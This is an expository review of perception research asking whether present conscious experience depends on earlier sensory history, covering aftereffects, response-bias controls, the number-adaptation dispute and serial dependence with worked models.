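# Does present conscious experience depend on earlier sensory history? Evidence from adaptation, serial dependence, priming and temporal integration

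## What would it mean for experience to depend on sensory history?

Sensory history is everything that has reached a person's eyes, ears and other senses so far. Perception scientists have found many ways in which it affects what the person then sees or hears, or at least what they report. After someone looks at one thing for a long time, the next thing can look different (adaptation). A judgement can shift towards something similar that the person perceived a few seconds earlier (serial dependence). An earlier exposure can make a later stimulus easier to process, even if the person made no effort to remember it (priming). Since the nineteenth century, psychologists and philosophers have asked what such effects imply about consciousness, including whether the present stimulus alone determines present experience.

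The waterfall illusion is the easiest case to try. After a viewer watches falling water for about a minute with still eyes, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. Robert Addams described this in 1834 at the Falls of Foyers in Scotland, and Wade (2017), in *Falling Waters and Rising Rocks*, asks why the illusion is named after the waterfall when the motion appears in the rocks. *Sigmund Exner's (1887) Einige Beobachtungen über Bewegungsnachbilder (Some Observations on Movement Aftereffects)* (Verstraten, Niehorster and colleagues, 2015) contains a translation of the Viennese physiologist's instructions for producing a similar effect with a cardboard disc marked with 15 evenly spaced sectors. The disc turns ten times a minute while the viewer fixates its centre for about a minute from 70 cm. When the disc stops, it appears to turn backwards.

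In such experiments, the earlier stimulus whose influence is in question, here the water, is the inducer. The stimulus present now, here the rocks, is the test stimulus. What the viewer consciously sees is the percept, and the change the water causes in it is an aftereffect.

### Three claims

Let *x* be the stimulus at the sense organs now, *s* the present state of the nervous system, and *e* the person's conscious experience. On the input-only claim, the current stimulus alone fixes the current conscious state:

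*e* = *f*(*x*)

Here *f* is whatever the nervous system does with its input. It can differ between people (a ripe tomato looks different to someone who is colour-blind), and the claim is only plausible for someone awake with working senses. But for any one such person *f* stays the same, so the same *x* must always produce the same *e*.

The trace claim adds a term:

*e* = *f*(*x*, *s*)

A trace is any effect of an earlier stimulus on the nervous system that still influences processing, such as a cell responding less than it did a minute ago. The past affects present experience only through the state *s*, which carries these effects of earlier *x*. If the same person were in exactly the same state twice and faced the same stimulus, the two experiences would be the same, even if the histories leading to them were different.

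If the constitutive claim is true, that last step is wrong, because the past itself is part of what makes a present experience what it is, over and above any trace it leaves. If *h* is the history itself, then *e* = *f*(*x*, *s*, *h*), and *h* can make a difference to *e* even when *x* and *s* stay the same.

A single pair of occasions with the same *x* but a different *e* would refute the input-only claim. The constitutive claim is harder to establish, because an experimenter would have to change a person's past while leaving the nervous system exactly as it was. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, remark that nobody can say with confidence when two brain states are identical, and that time travel would be the obvious tool for the job.

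Even in the case of the waterfall, *x* has to mean the pattern at the sense organ, which can change while the object in the world stays still. Addams thought that the rocks seemed to move because the viewer's eyes, having followed the water down, kept making pursuit movements without the viewer's knowledge. If he had been right, the image of the rocks would have slid across the retina, so the input would have differed and the illusion would not have counted against the input-only claim. Wade reports that Silvanus Thompson challenged this explanation in 1880 with evidence that a viewer can see two aftereffects at once, rotating in opposite directions. No eye movement could produce both. A loss of sensitivity in the sense organ belongs to *s*.

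### James and Helmholtz

The classic statement of the trace claim is in the chapter on the stream of thought in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James argued that when the same piano key is struck with the same force, we hear the same object each time but may not have the same sensation. People are poor judges of whether a sensation recurs because they attend to things and hardly notice the sensations that reveal them. The grass outside his window looked the same green in sun and in shade, yet a painter would need dark brown for one part and bright yellow for another.

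His main argument that no sensation ever recurs exactly is physiological. Every sensation corresponds to some action in the brain, so a person could have exactly the same sensation twice only with "an unmodified brain". That is impossible, because everything that has happened in between has altered the brain.

The conclusion is stronger than the trace claim supports. If *e* = *f*(*x*, *s*), then a difference in experience requires a difference in *x* or *s*, but the reverse does not follow. Two slightly different brain states might yield the same experience, just as 2 and −2 have the same square. Morgan and colleagues make the parallel point that two lights must look alike if they send the brain identical signals, but can also look alike when their signals differ, as they can to someone who has lost colour vision through brain damage. James knew that he needed a further premise, and presumed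 that every change in the brain has some effect on feeling. The trace claim does not need this presumption, because it requires only that some changes in *s* alter what a person experiences.

James's short-range examples are closer to what experimenters later measured. Silence sounds delicious after noise, and a note sounds different in a rising scale than in a falling one. When thunder crashes, a listener hears thunder breaking upon silence and contrasting with it, rather than "thunder pure". James's explanation has the form *e* = *f*(*x*, *s*). He supposed that if one tract of the brain was vividly excited a moment ago, then a second, and now a third, the present consciousness comes from the third together with the "dying vibrations" of the other two.

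James also writes in the thunder passage that the listener feels the silence as just gone. He thought this feeling depends on brain processes that are still running down. Someone could instead take it as a step towards the constitutive claim, with the past silence as an ingredient of the present experience.

Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, had reached a related view by a different route. His 1878 address *The Facts of Perception* describes what he had earlier called unconscious inferences. Each has the form of a syllogism whose major premise is a rule built up from many past impressions, which have "long since disappeared from memory". The minor premise is the new impression, and the conclusion is what the person perceives. He compared this to a native language, whose words an adult understands at once without knowing when or from which examples he learned them. By then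 he still held the theory but had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference", because he feared readers would confuse it with an idea of Schopenhauer's followers that he thought obscure and unjustified.

Patton's *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology* describes a walker in a strange city at dusk who sees a long shadow on the pavement as the shadow of a building with a jutting window. The walker then notices a harbour across the way and sees the same sensory material as a ship with a sail. Long habit supplied the building, but nothing in the experience distinguished habit's contribution from the rest. Helmholtz himself wrote that remembered images and present sensations work together without being separate in consciousness.

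Helmholtz did leave room for something like the input-only claim. In Patton's translation of the *Physiological Optics*, he reserves a special term for a percept that contains only what comes from present sensation, and that a person could have without any memory of earlier experience. He also proposes a test for pure sensation: if experience can turn some feature of what a person sees into its opposite, that feature was never sensation. He expected qualities such as colour to pass this test and most of spatial vision to fail it. James disagreed even about colour, holding that what came before affects how we experience the simplest patch of green. Aftereffects bear on this disagreement because they involve simple features of this kind.

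Helmholtz's view has modern supporters. Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr (2023), in *Serial Dependence in Perception*, write that most researchers now take perception to depend on context over space and time as well as on immediate input. They open with a well-known picture that most people first see as scattered black and white shapes. After a while, or with a hint, people see a dalmatian, and from then on they see it every time they look at the picture, even years later. In mathematical versions of the theory, the percept results from combining sensory data with a prior, which is an expectation shaped by past experience.

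### Recall, implicit memory and "beyond memory"

The past uncontroversially affects the present through memory, but the word "memory" covers several things. Schacter's *Implicit Memory* (1987) set out definitions that became standard. Explicit memory appears when a task requires conscious recollection of earlier experiences, such as listing words read a few minutes ago. Implicit memory appears when earlier experiences help with a task that doesn't require conscious recollection, such as completing a word from fragments of its letters. Schacter meant these terms to describe a person's experience at the time of the test, and left open whether they involve one memory system or several. Here, "explicit recall" means deliberate, conscious remembering of an earlier event.

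Neurologists had observed the difference long before it was named. Édouard Claparède reported in 1911 that an amnesic woman refused to shake his hand after he had pricked her with a pin, though she could not remember the pinprick. In 1912, Schneider repeatedly showed amnesic patients fragmented pictures. The patients needed less and less of each picture to identify it, though they did not remember seeing any of them.

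Schneider's patients come closest to the subject here, but Schacter's definition of implicit memory concerns performance. A patient who names a picture sooner may be seeing the fragments differently, or the fragments may look the same as before and only the name may come faster. Evidence of implicit memory is therefore not yet evidence of a changed percept.

The claim that history affects experience "beyond memory" can mean two things. The modest meaning is that an earlier stimulus affects experience whether or not the person recalls it. Most people who see rocks drift after watching a waterfall remember the waterfall, but they do not have to think back to it for the rocks to seem to move. The radical meaning is that the past would matter to present experience even if nothing in the nervous system carried its effects forward. Only the constitutive claim requires this. If any stored trace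 counts as memory, then adaptation is a kind of memory, and the trace claim is entirely about memory.

### Percept, memory and response

Researchers cannot inspect another person's experience, so they rely on reports, such as a key press, a rating, or a line that someone has turned to match another. An inducer can affect a report by changing the percept. It can instead distort the person's memory of the percept before they answer, or bias the response, for example by making a person who is unsure more willing to give one answer than the other. Perception scientists use the word "appearance" for how a stimulus looks or sounds to someone, as opposed to how they judge or report it. Most disputes about sensory history are about whether an effect changes appearance.

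The most direct method is reproduction. A person sees a tilted grating (a patch of parallel stripes), for example, and then sets an adjustable stimulus to the tilt they saw. Each trial gives an error with a size and a direction, which researchers can plot against the difference in tilt between the present grating and the previous one. The drawback is that the person usually answers after the grating has gone, so the method also tests memory.

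In a forced-choice task, a person must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold (2019), in *Confidence as a diagnostic tool for perceptual aftereffects*, showed people a cloud of 100 dots for one second. Up to 30 per cent of the dots moved together, left or right, and the rest moved randomly. Each person reported which way the cloud was moving, and then whether their confidence in that answer was high or low. The share of "right" answers rises in an S-shaped curve as the motion goes from strongly left to strongly right, and the point where it crosses 50 per cent is the point of subjective equality. This term generally means the value at which a person judges two stimuli to be the same, and here it is the motion that seems to go neither way. For 15 people with no earlier exposure, it averaged 0.43 per cent leftward, or practically zero. After they had watched leftward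 motion, it was 11.67 per cent leftward. It shifted towards the motion they had watched because the dots now seemed to move more to the right, and it took real leftward motion to cancel that illusion.

This number can shift without any change in how things look. Signal detection theory, the usual model of such choices, assumes that the observer compares a noisy internal signal with a criterion, a cut-off between one answer and the other. Moving either the signal or the criterion can produce the same curve. Morgan and colleagues describe people judging whether the middle one of three blobs lay above or below the line through the outer two. When these people followed a rule of answering "up" whenever they were unsure, the curve moved sideways and kept its slope, as it might have done under a real illusion, even though the blobs looked no different.

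Gallagher and colleagues used confidence to distinguish a change in perception from a change in how people choose their answers. They showed people randomly moving dots with an arrow above them, followed by a test cloud of dots. People were told to answer in the arrow's direction, or in another condition against it, when they could not tell which way the test cloud was moving. The instruction shifted their left-right answers, but they remained least confident about the same clouds as before. A real change in perception should shift both, because the cloud that now looks balanced between left and right should also be the one people are least sure about.

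Morgan and colleagues prefer to design experiments so that guessing can't produce the effect they are testing for. In one experiment, people watched two patches of stripes drifting in opposite directions, then judged which of two new patches in the same places was moving faster. Each new patch could drift left or right, and the four combinations came in random order. No simple rule such as "when in doubt, say the top one" could mimic an aftereffect across all four. The aftereffect still appeared, with patches looking slower when they moved in the same direction as the earlier patch in the same place.

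They also accept much cruder evidence, such as a large audience gasping at a demonstration, which a subtle change in everyone's criterion is unlikely to explain. The waterfall illusion meets that standard, but the aftereffect that Winawer and colleagues reported from imagined motion does not, because it shifted the curve by less than the conventional measure of a just noticeable difference.

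## Does looking at one thing for a while change how the next thing looks?

In a typical adaptation experiment, people first judge a test stimulus to give a baseline. They then look at another stimulus, called the adaptor, and judge the test stimulus again. The size of the aftereffect is the difference between the two judgments.

James Gibson and Minnie Radner used this design on tilt in 1937. People looked at a tilted line for four minutes and then turned another line until it looked vertical. They set it leaning slightly towards the adaptor, because a truly vertical line now seemed to lean the other way. This tilt aftereffect peaks at about 3°, when adaptor and test differ by about 20°. If they differ by much more than 50°, the effect usually reverses and the test line seems to lean towards the adaptor, by half a degree at most. However, *Dissociable Perceptual Effects of Visual Adaptation*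 (2009) reports no reversal in 12 people, whose aftereffect was largest with adaptors near 15°.

*Probing the neurochemical basis of synaesthesia using psychophysics* (2014) describes a more recent version that uses forced choice. People first said whether shapes tilted by up to 4° leaned left or right. They then looked for 90 seconds at a shape tilted by 15° or 40°, letting their eyes wander over it so that it would not leave an afterimage. Then they judged tilted shapes again, each shown for a tenth of a second. After every ten trials they looked at the adapting shape for another five seconds to keep the aftereffect from fading during the test.

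The motion aftereffect can be much larger relative to what people can detect, as Gallagher and colleagues found with clouds of dots. Colour afterimages are even easier to see. Anyone who stares at a bright red square for 20 seconds and then looks at a white wall will see a green square there.

### The channel account

Most explanations of the tilt aftereffect start from channels, which are groups of neurons that respond most strongly to one value of a feature, such as a particular tilt, and less to values further away. One channel's response is not enough to identify a line's tilt, because a faint line at the preferred tilt and a bold line at another tilt can produce the same response. The tilt a person sees therefore depends on the balance of responses across channels.

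Suppose there are three channels, tuned to −15°, 0° and +15°, where plus means clockwise. A vertical line produces responses of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. If the perceived tilt is the mean of the three preferred tilts, weighted by the responses, the line looks vertical:

(−15 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 15 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0°

Now someone stares at a line tilted by +15°, and this cuts the gain of the +15° channel (how strongly it responds to a given input) by 40 per cent. The same vertical line now produces 0.5, 1 and 0.3:

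(−15 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 15 × 0.3) / (0.5 + 1 + 0.3) = −3 / 1.8 ≈ −1.7°

So the line looks tilted anticlockwise, away from the adaptor. The stimulus *x* is the same on both occasions, but the gain of one channel, part of the state *s*, has changed, and the percept has changed with it.

The example uses three channels, but the brain has many, and nobody knows whether it takes a weighted mean. The example also lets only one channel adapt. If the 0° channel responds to a +15° line at half strength, it should lose some gain too. With a loss of 20 per cent, the responses would be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and the line would look tilted by about −1.9°, so this changes the result little. A more important limitation is that, in this model, losing gain on the adaptor's side always pushes the percept away from the adaptor, so the model can't produce the attraction that some researchers find at large angles.

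The philosopher Ned Block (2022) writes in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* that adaptation lowers the sensitivity of neurons tuned to the adaptor, but can also shift their preferred tilt away from it by as much as 10°, which can work against the first effect. This is one reason he rejects the common idea that adapted neurons are simply tired. Fatigue would not explain why an aftereffect sometimes makes the next stimulus look more like the adaptor. Gekas and Mamassian (2025) add in *Attractive and repulsive visual aftereffects depend on stimulus contrast* that the direction of the aftereffect can depend on how strongly the stimuli stand out from their background.

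Features such as blur seem to work differently. Block describes them as having a neutral point, or norm, between two opposed pools of neurons. Looking at a very blurry picture shifts the balance between the pools, so an ordinary picture then looks too sharp. With opposed pools, the aftereffect should be largest when adaptor and test are far apart, whereas with many separate channels it should be largest when they are fairly close, as in the tilt aftereffect.

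Block, like most textbooks, explains colour afterimages by opposed pairs of colours such as red and green, although he allows that the retina's cones contribute. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025) argues that the cones alone explain them. Cones are light-sensitive cells, and most people have three types, each most sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. Strong light of one colour reduces the sensitivity of some types more than others, so a white wall seen afterwards produces an unbalanced signal. A quantitative model of this process predicts the colours that people see. If this account is right, the trace behind a colour afterimage lies in the eye rather than the brain. The colour seen on the wall still depends on what the person looked at earlier, since the light from the wall has not changed.

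### From half a second to months

Webster (2015) notes that researchers usually define visual adaptation as a brief, temporary change, but that the visual system adjusts to its surroundings over timescales from milliseconds to millennia. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* (2021), an adaptor shown for only half a second produced a tilt aftereffect and a colour aftereffect in all 16 observers. After a longer exposure, the motion aftereffect usually lasts seconds to minutes.

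The McCollough effect can last for months. To produce it, a person looks for a few minutes at red and black horizontal stripes alternating with green and black vertical ones. Afterwards, the white parts of black-and-white stripes look greenish if the stripes are horizontal and pinkish if they are vertical. When the viewer tilts their head by 90°, the colours swap, because the effect depends on the orientation of the stripes on the retina.

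Jones and Holding (1975) found that testing the McCollough effect weakens it. People tested repeatedly lost the effect within days, but people first tested nearly three months after about 15 minutes of exposure still had it. Measuring how long the effect lasts on its own therefore requires different people for each delay. Block suggests that most aftereffects are short because almost anything a person looks at next will undo them, whereas people seldom see the particular patterns that would undo a McCollough effect. Mollon argued in 1974 that the persistence of such aftereffects makes them more like conditioning, in which an animal learns that two things go together, than like ordinary sensory adaptation.

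Lunghi, Burr and Morrone (2011) covered one eye of adult volunteers for 150 minutes with a translucent patch, which let in light but no patterns. They then showed each eye a different image. People usually see such images alternately, a few seconds at a time (binocular rivalry). Once the patch came off, volunteers saw the covered eye's image for about twice as long as the other eye's, and some difference remained for up to 90 minutes. Images in the covered eye also appeared to have higher contrast. The researchers proposed that the visual cortex had amplified the signal from the eye with the weaker input.

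Colour perception can shift over days. Neitz and colleagues (2002) had adults wear coloured filters for several hours a day. The yellow that looked neither reddish nor greenish to them shifted over those days, and stayed different for days after they stopped wearing the filters. The cones recover from coloured light far faster than that, so something later in the visual system must have changed as well. Something similar may happen over a lifetime. The lens of the eye yellows considerably with age, but white paper goes on looking white. Block does not count this as adaptation in his sense, because it is neither brief nor temporary. The effect is still a problem for the input-only claim, because the light that reaches the retina through a yellowed lens would look yellow to a younger person. But it is a weaker case than the others, since the claim allows *f* to differ between people, and its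 defenders might say that an old person has a different *f* from their younger self. They can hardly say this about an effect that appears in half a second.

Webster, Werner and Field argue in *Adaptation and the Phenomenology of Perception* that, because adaptation never stops, the things that stand out in any scene are those that differ from what the viewer is currently adapted to. On this view, aftereffects are just the cases in which this constant process becomes easy to notice.

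### Appearance or response bias

People can see most of these effects immediately, which is good evidence that the effects change appearance. Colour afterimages are striking, as is the apparent drift of rocks after watching a waterfall. A tilt of 2° or 3° is subtler, but people with normal sight can see it in a single demonstration. For smaller aftereffects, a shift in the point of subjective equality is not enough to show a change in appearance.

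Block points out that many aftereffects are retinotopic, meaning that they affect only the part of the retina that the adaptor stimulated and move when the eyes move. He writes that nobody has ever found a criterion shift that does this. Phillips and Firestone (2023), in *Visual adaptation and the purpose of perception*, accept this argument for retinotopic effects but not for effects tied to a place in the world, since an observer could decide to favour the answer "rightward" only for things at the spot where they had been staring. For the same reason, an aftereffect that appears in only one half of the screen is some evidence against a criterion shift but doesn't rule one out.

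Other researchers have extended the confidence test of Gallagher and colleagues, in which a real change of appearance should move the point where people are least sure. *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* (Burr, 2026) reviews a control experiment in which Maldonado Moscoso and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare numbers of dots and doubled the points for one of the two answers. The answers shifted, much as they do after adaptation, but people remained least confident about the same displays as before. Burr also describes a 2021 finding by Gallagher and colleagues that looking at still photographs that imply movement shifts people's judgements of moving dots but not the point of lowest confidence. This suggests that the photographs change what people answer and not what they see.

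The test detects people who change their answers when unsure or lean towards the better-paid answer, but it can miss another kind of bias. If adaptation moved a person's internal boundary between "left" and "right", and they based their confidence on how far the signal was from that boundary, their least confident point would move too, even if everything looked the same. The reward experiment shows only that a bias can shift answers without shifting confidence. A shift in confidence is therefore better evidence of a change in appearance when people can also see the aftereffect for themselves, or when it is confined to part of the visual field.

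### Faces and bodies

After a minute spent looking at an angry face, a face halfway between angry and fearful looks more fearful. Similar aftereffects exist for gender, identity and several other properties that seem very different from tilt or colour. Storrs (2015), in *Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?*, uses an experiment by Matsumiya to explain why these aftereffects may not be perceptual. People who had felt a mask of a smiling face were more likely to label pictures of faces as sad rather than happy. The mask may have changed how the pictures looked, or people may have followed a rule, perhaps without knowing it, of answering "different from the mask" when in doubt. Psychologists know many cases in which earlier experience changes people's judgements without changing how things look. For example, people judge a moderately qualified job applicant as less qualified after reading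 the CV of an excellent one.

Confidence data now favour the perceptual explanation for faces that people see rather than touch. *Negative affect interacts with perceptual affective biases* (2026) reports that adapting to a face's identity or expression shifted people's uncertainty along with their answers. This result doesn't show what adapted. *Visual adaptation and face perception* (2011) points out that a change early in vision is passed on to later stages. For example, a person who stares at a negative of a portrait and then looks at a blank wall can see a face, although the adaptation took place in the light-sensitive cells of the retina.

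Researchers try to separate low-level from high-level adaptation by making the adaptor and test differ in their simple features. Face aftereffects mostly survive a change in size or position, but they are strongest when adaptor and test form the same image on the retina. *Body posture aftereffects* (2025) found that people who had looked at slouched bodies saw later bodies as more upright, but the effect was not significant when the adaptor and test bodies faced different ways. People had most likely adapted to a curve bending in one direction rather than to slouching itself. *A tilt after-effect for images of buildings* (Ismail, Solomon and colleagues, 2016) did find an aftereffect when the simple features differed. People adapted to slightly tilted pictures of houses that contained only the roughly vertical lines, and this still produced a tilt aftereffect in pictures that contained only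 the roughly horizontal ones.

If the second face looks more fearful than it otherwise would have, earlier input has changed present experience, and it matters little whether the trace lies in neurons that respond to faces or to curves. The doubt Storrs raised matters much more, and it remains for effects that cross from touch to sight.

### The dispute over number

The longest recent dispute about an aftereffect concerns number. In a demonstration by Burr and Ross (2008), a person stares for 30 seconds at a point with about 200 dots to its left and 10 to its right. When 30 dots then appear on each side, the right side seems to have many more. In their experiments, adapting to 400 dots reduced the apparent number in a display of 100 by 70 per cent. Burr and Ross concluded that people see number directly, much as they see colour, because both adapt.

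Critics first argued that people were adapting to density, since more dots in the same space are packed closer together. Later experimenters varied the size of the area the dots covered, and the aftereffect remained. Joining pairs of dots with thin lines makes a display look less numerous, although it adds ink, and Fornaciai, Cicchini and Burr (2016) found that adaptation with these displays depended on the apparent number of dots.

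Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024), in *Number adaptation*, proposed a different explanation, the old news hypothesis. Vision tends to filter out things that have been there for a while. In Troxler fading, for instance, an unchanging patch at the edge of vision disappears within seconds. After someone has looked at 200 dots, many of the 30 new ones will fall on or near where old ones were. On this account, the visual system treats these as the same objects and filters them out, so the person sees fewer dots without having adapted to number itself.

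If the hypothesis is right, an adaptor should have more effect when its dots coincide with the test dots. Yousif and colleagues showed 20 people two adaptors at once, one with dots in all the places where test dots would appear and one with dots in none of them. Participants judged the test dots on the side without overlap more numerous 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect was weaker when a pause of 400 milliseconds separated adaptor and test. The hypothesis also implies that adaptation can only make displays look emptier. Yousif and colleagues invited readers to adapt to a few dots instead, and predicted that they would notice no change.

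Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024) replied, in a paper also titled *Number adaptation*, that the overlap effect was real but tiny. Choosing one side 59 per cent of the time corresponds to a third of a just noticeable difference, the difference that people detect 75 per cent of the time. With the pause, the effect fell to a fifth of a just noticeable difference. In their own experiment, five seconds with 100 dots made 50 dots look like about 32, a drop of 35 per cent and more than two just noticeable differences. The drop was the same whether the test dots all fell on the positions of old dots, all avoided them, or were placed at random. Adapting to 6 dots made 12 dots look 16 per cent more numerous on average.

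In *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity*, Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues (2026) then tested this reverse effect on 30 people who had never taken part in such an experiment. Each trial showed 6 or 24 dots for five seconds, followed by a patch of 12 in the same place and a patch of varying number elsewhere. The two patches seemed equal when the second had 11.9 dots before adaptation, 9.9 after adaptation to 24 dots, and 12.8 after adaptation to 6. The reverse effect is thus about 8 per cent, half the earlier estimate, and 24 of the 30 people showed it. Participants were least confident and slowest to answer near the new points of equality rather than the old ones. They had not been asked to answer quickly, so they are unlikely to have produced the pattern of response times on purpose.

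Pupil responses provide evidence that does not depend on what people choose to report. The pupil reacts more strongly to the brightness of a display when it has more dots. Caponi and colleagues (2024), whose work Burr reviews, found that after adaptation this reaction depended on the apparent number of dots, not the actual number.

Burr's group has also reported that hearing rapid tones or tapping a hand quickly makes a later display of dots look less numerous. The old-news account could not explain this, since a tap leaves no old dots behind. But Yousif and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of tones, and they find the demonstrations unconvincing. Burr and colleagues count eight studies that found effects of sounds, touches or taps, several of them from their own laboratory. Burr agrees that casual demonstrations do not show these effects. The evidence for them comes from careful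 measurement and the confidence test, so the gap in that test matters most here.

The two sides also disagree about the effect of colour. Yousif and colleagues say that the aftereffect disappears when the adaptor dots are blue and the test dots green, as the old news account predicts if a new colour makes a dot count as new. Burr says that it shrinks but remains significant. Durgin, who raised the density objection in 2008, thinks the criticisms of number adaptation are well motivated but that the old news account is too tied to particular dots (*Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity*, 2025). In 2026, Yousif and Clarke still thought number adaptation was unlikely to be genuine. The equal drop with and without overlap seems very hard to explain on their account, at least in the version that depends on where each dot lies.

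The input-only claim is false whichever side of this dispute is right. Yousif and colleagues say that the test display looks markedly different after the adaptor, and that the original demonstration is phenomenologically striking. They disagree with Burr about whether the viewer sees all the dots as a smaller number or fails to see some of them, but both are changes in appearance caused by an earlier stimulus. The number aftereffect from a crowded display is therefore a clear case, like the tilt, motion, colour and McCollough effects. The reverse effect is probably a small change in appearance too. The effects of tones and taps are less certain, and the aftereffect of still photographs looks like a bias in how people answer.

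### Is adaptation a mark of perception?

Burr and Ross reasoned that if something adapts, vision must represent it. Many researchers still reason this way. *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction* (2025), for example, treats adaptation as a sign that people see, rather than merely infer, one object causing another to move. Block, who gives the most developed defence of the principle, thinks adaptation is the most useful single sign that a process belongs to perception rather than thought.

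If a cough or a burst of noise replaces one speech sound in a word, listeners usually hear the missing sound anyway. Samuel (1997) tested whether these illusory sounds can cause adaptation. Listeners heard a list of words such as "academic" and "armadillo", then classified ambiguous sounds as *b* or *d*. After real *d* sounds, they heard more of the ambiguous ones as *b*. The same happened, more weakly, when noise had replaced every *d*. It did not happen when silence had replaced them, which also did not make people hear a *d*. So adaptation depends partly on what listeners hear, not only on the sound that reaches their ears.

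Samuel found that "gift" was no better an adaptor than the nonsense word "giss", which begins with the same sound, so knowing the word did not add to the adaptation. Block concludes that researchers can use adaptation to distinguish hearing a sound from recognising a word. Another group, however, did find adaptation to written words. Block suspects this is because practised readers have a visual area specialised for words.

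He does not claim that adaptation proves perception. He explains the aftereffect of imagined motion, for instance, by saying that imagination uses perceptual materials. He also does not claim that everything perceived must adapt. Phillips and Firestone think the exceptions are more serious than he allows. When people try to produce random digits, they rarely give the same digit twice in a row. In a standard model of this behaviour, a criterion shifts after each answer, making that answer less likely to be repeated. This looks much like adaptation, but the process has nothing to do with perception. There may also be perceived properties that do not adapt. People see things as near or far and as left or right, but looking at many things on the left does not obviously make the next one look further right.

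Clarke, Olugbusi and Yousif (2026), in *Ensemble size perception as a case study of the bounds of adaptation*, looked for a perceived feature that does not adapt. People viewed arrays of dots for 25 seconds and then judged which of two new arrays had the larger average or total dot size. Viewing arrays with a larger total size shifted their judgements. Viewing arrays with a larger average size did not, even when they were judging average size. Many researchers think that people perceive average size directly, and if so, some of what we perceive does not adapt. Each experiment had only 20 people and could have missed a small effect, but the difference between the effects of total and average size was reliable.

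Phillips and Firestone mainly object that Block's own argument depends little on adaptation. To show that an aftereffect is perceptual and not a change of criterion, Block points to its location on the retina or to how the test stimulus looks. This evidence would be just as strong if the effect were not a case of adaptation. The objection seems right, and it applies to any inference from an aftereffect to experience. Block also believes that perception can be unconscious, so even a perfect mark of perception would not be a mark of experience. The tilt aftereffect is evidence about consciousness because people consciously see the line as tilted.

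## Does something seen a few seconds ago bias what is seen now?

Most aftereffects push a percept away from the adaptor, but serial dependence pulls judgements towards the earlier stimulus, which people have often seen for only a fraction of a second. *Facilitating Stable Representations* (Corbett, Fischer and Whitney, 2011) reported an early example. People estimated the number of dots in brief displays, and the same number came back one or more trials (rounds of stimulus and answer) later. The two estimates were more independent when they were further apart in time or the displays were in different parts of the visual field, which implies that something carried over from one display to the next.

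### The experiments of 2014

Jason Fischer and David Whitney (2014) showed people gratings in random orientations and asked them to reproduce the tilt of each one. According to a review by Cicchini and colleagues, people tended to err toward the tilt of the previous grating. This bias first grew with the difference in tilt between the two gratings, then shrank as the difference became large.

People gave no answer on a quarter of the trials. The bias was just as strong after these trials, so people were not simply repeating their last setting. The bias was also weaker when successive gratings were far apart, and it extended over about 20° of visual angle (a fist at arm's length covers roughly 10°). A habit of giving certain answers would not depend on where the grating was.

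Manassi, Murai and Whitney (2023), in *Serial dependence in visual perception*, combined the results of later experiments. Of 22 publications on tilt, 19 found attraction, and the median bias at its peak was 2.2°. That is not far below the 3° tilt aftereffect that Gibson and Radner produced with four minutes of adaptation. The bias fades over about 12 to 20 seconds, or three to five trials. Because most experiments run at a steady pace, it is hard to say whether elapsed time or intervening stimuli make the bias fade. Manassi and colleagues also found that the bias keeps half its strength at distances of more than 10° of visual angle.

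The other founding experiment was about number. In *Compressive mapping of number to space reflects dynamic encoding mechanisms* (Cicchini, Anobile and Burr, 2014), five adults saw clouds of 2 to 86 dots, each for about a quarter of a second. After each cloud, they clicked on a line running from 1 on the left to 100 on the right to show how many dots they had seen. For clouds of more than five dots, the answer moved towards the previous number by an average of about 8 per cent of the difference between the two numbers. This rose to 12 per cent when people had to do a hard task with coloured shapes at the same time, so a previous cloud with 40 more dots would raise the answer by about five.

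The answers did not depend on the number of dots in the next cloud. This control is useful because a statistical artefact could easily have linked each answer to the next trial as well as the previous one.

Young children and adults without schooling tend to put 10 near the middle of a line from 1 to 100. Many researchers had taken this as a sign that the brain encodes numbers on a logarithmic scale. In 2014, Cicchini and colleagues argued that serial dependence could produce this pattern without such a scale. A large number usually comes after a smaller one, which pulls the answer down. People judge small numbers more precisely, so the previous trial has little effect on those answers.

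Kim and Opfer (2018) found the same bend in people's first answers, when there was no earlier trial to influence them. Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, accepted that this was a serious challenge. They gave 78 adults nine trials each, and the answers were most compressed on the first trial and became more linear afterwards. If serial dependence had been the only cause, the first trial should have been the least compressed. Cicchini and colleagues still reject the logarithmic scale, but now explain the bend by uncertainty and people's prior assumptions. None of this affects the finding that each answer leans towards the previous number, which the 2014 data show directly.

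Researchers have since reported similar attraction in judgements of position, colour, faces, body size and the rate of a series of sounds, and in ratings of smells.

### The weighted average

Cicchini and colleagues explain serial dependence with a model in which the answer is a weighted average of the present stimulus and the previous one:

response = (1 − *w*) × current + *w* × previous

*w* = σ²curr / (σ²prev + σ²curr + *d*²)

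Here σcurr and σprev measure the noise in the person's internal signals for the current and previous stimuli. Each σ is the standard deviation of the signals the same grating would produce if it were shown many times. The difference between the two stimuli is *d*. The previous stimulus gets more weight when the current signal is noisy, the previous one was reliable, and the two stimuli are similar.

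Suppose that both σ are 10° and the gratings differ by 10°. Then *w* = 100 / (100 + 100 + 100) = 0.33, and the bias, *w* × *d*, is 3.3°. If a grating at 20° followed one at 30°, the person would on average report 23.3°. The table gives the results for other differences. The last column is the total error, which would be 10° at every difference if the person ignored the previous grating.

| Difference *d* | Weight *w* | Bias | Total error |
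|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0° | 7.1° |
| 5° | 0.44 | 2.2° | 7.5° |
| 10° | 0.33 | 3.3° | 8.2° |
| 14° | 0.25 | 3.5° | 8.6° |
| 30° | 0.09 | 2.7° | 9.5° |
| 60° | 0.03 | 1.6° | 9.9° |

The bias peaks at 3.5° when *d* is about 14°. It is smaller when the gratings are almost the same, because the answer has hardly any distance to move even though the previous grating has a lot of weight, and when they are very different, because the previous grating then has very little weight.

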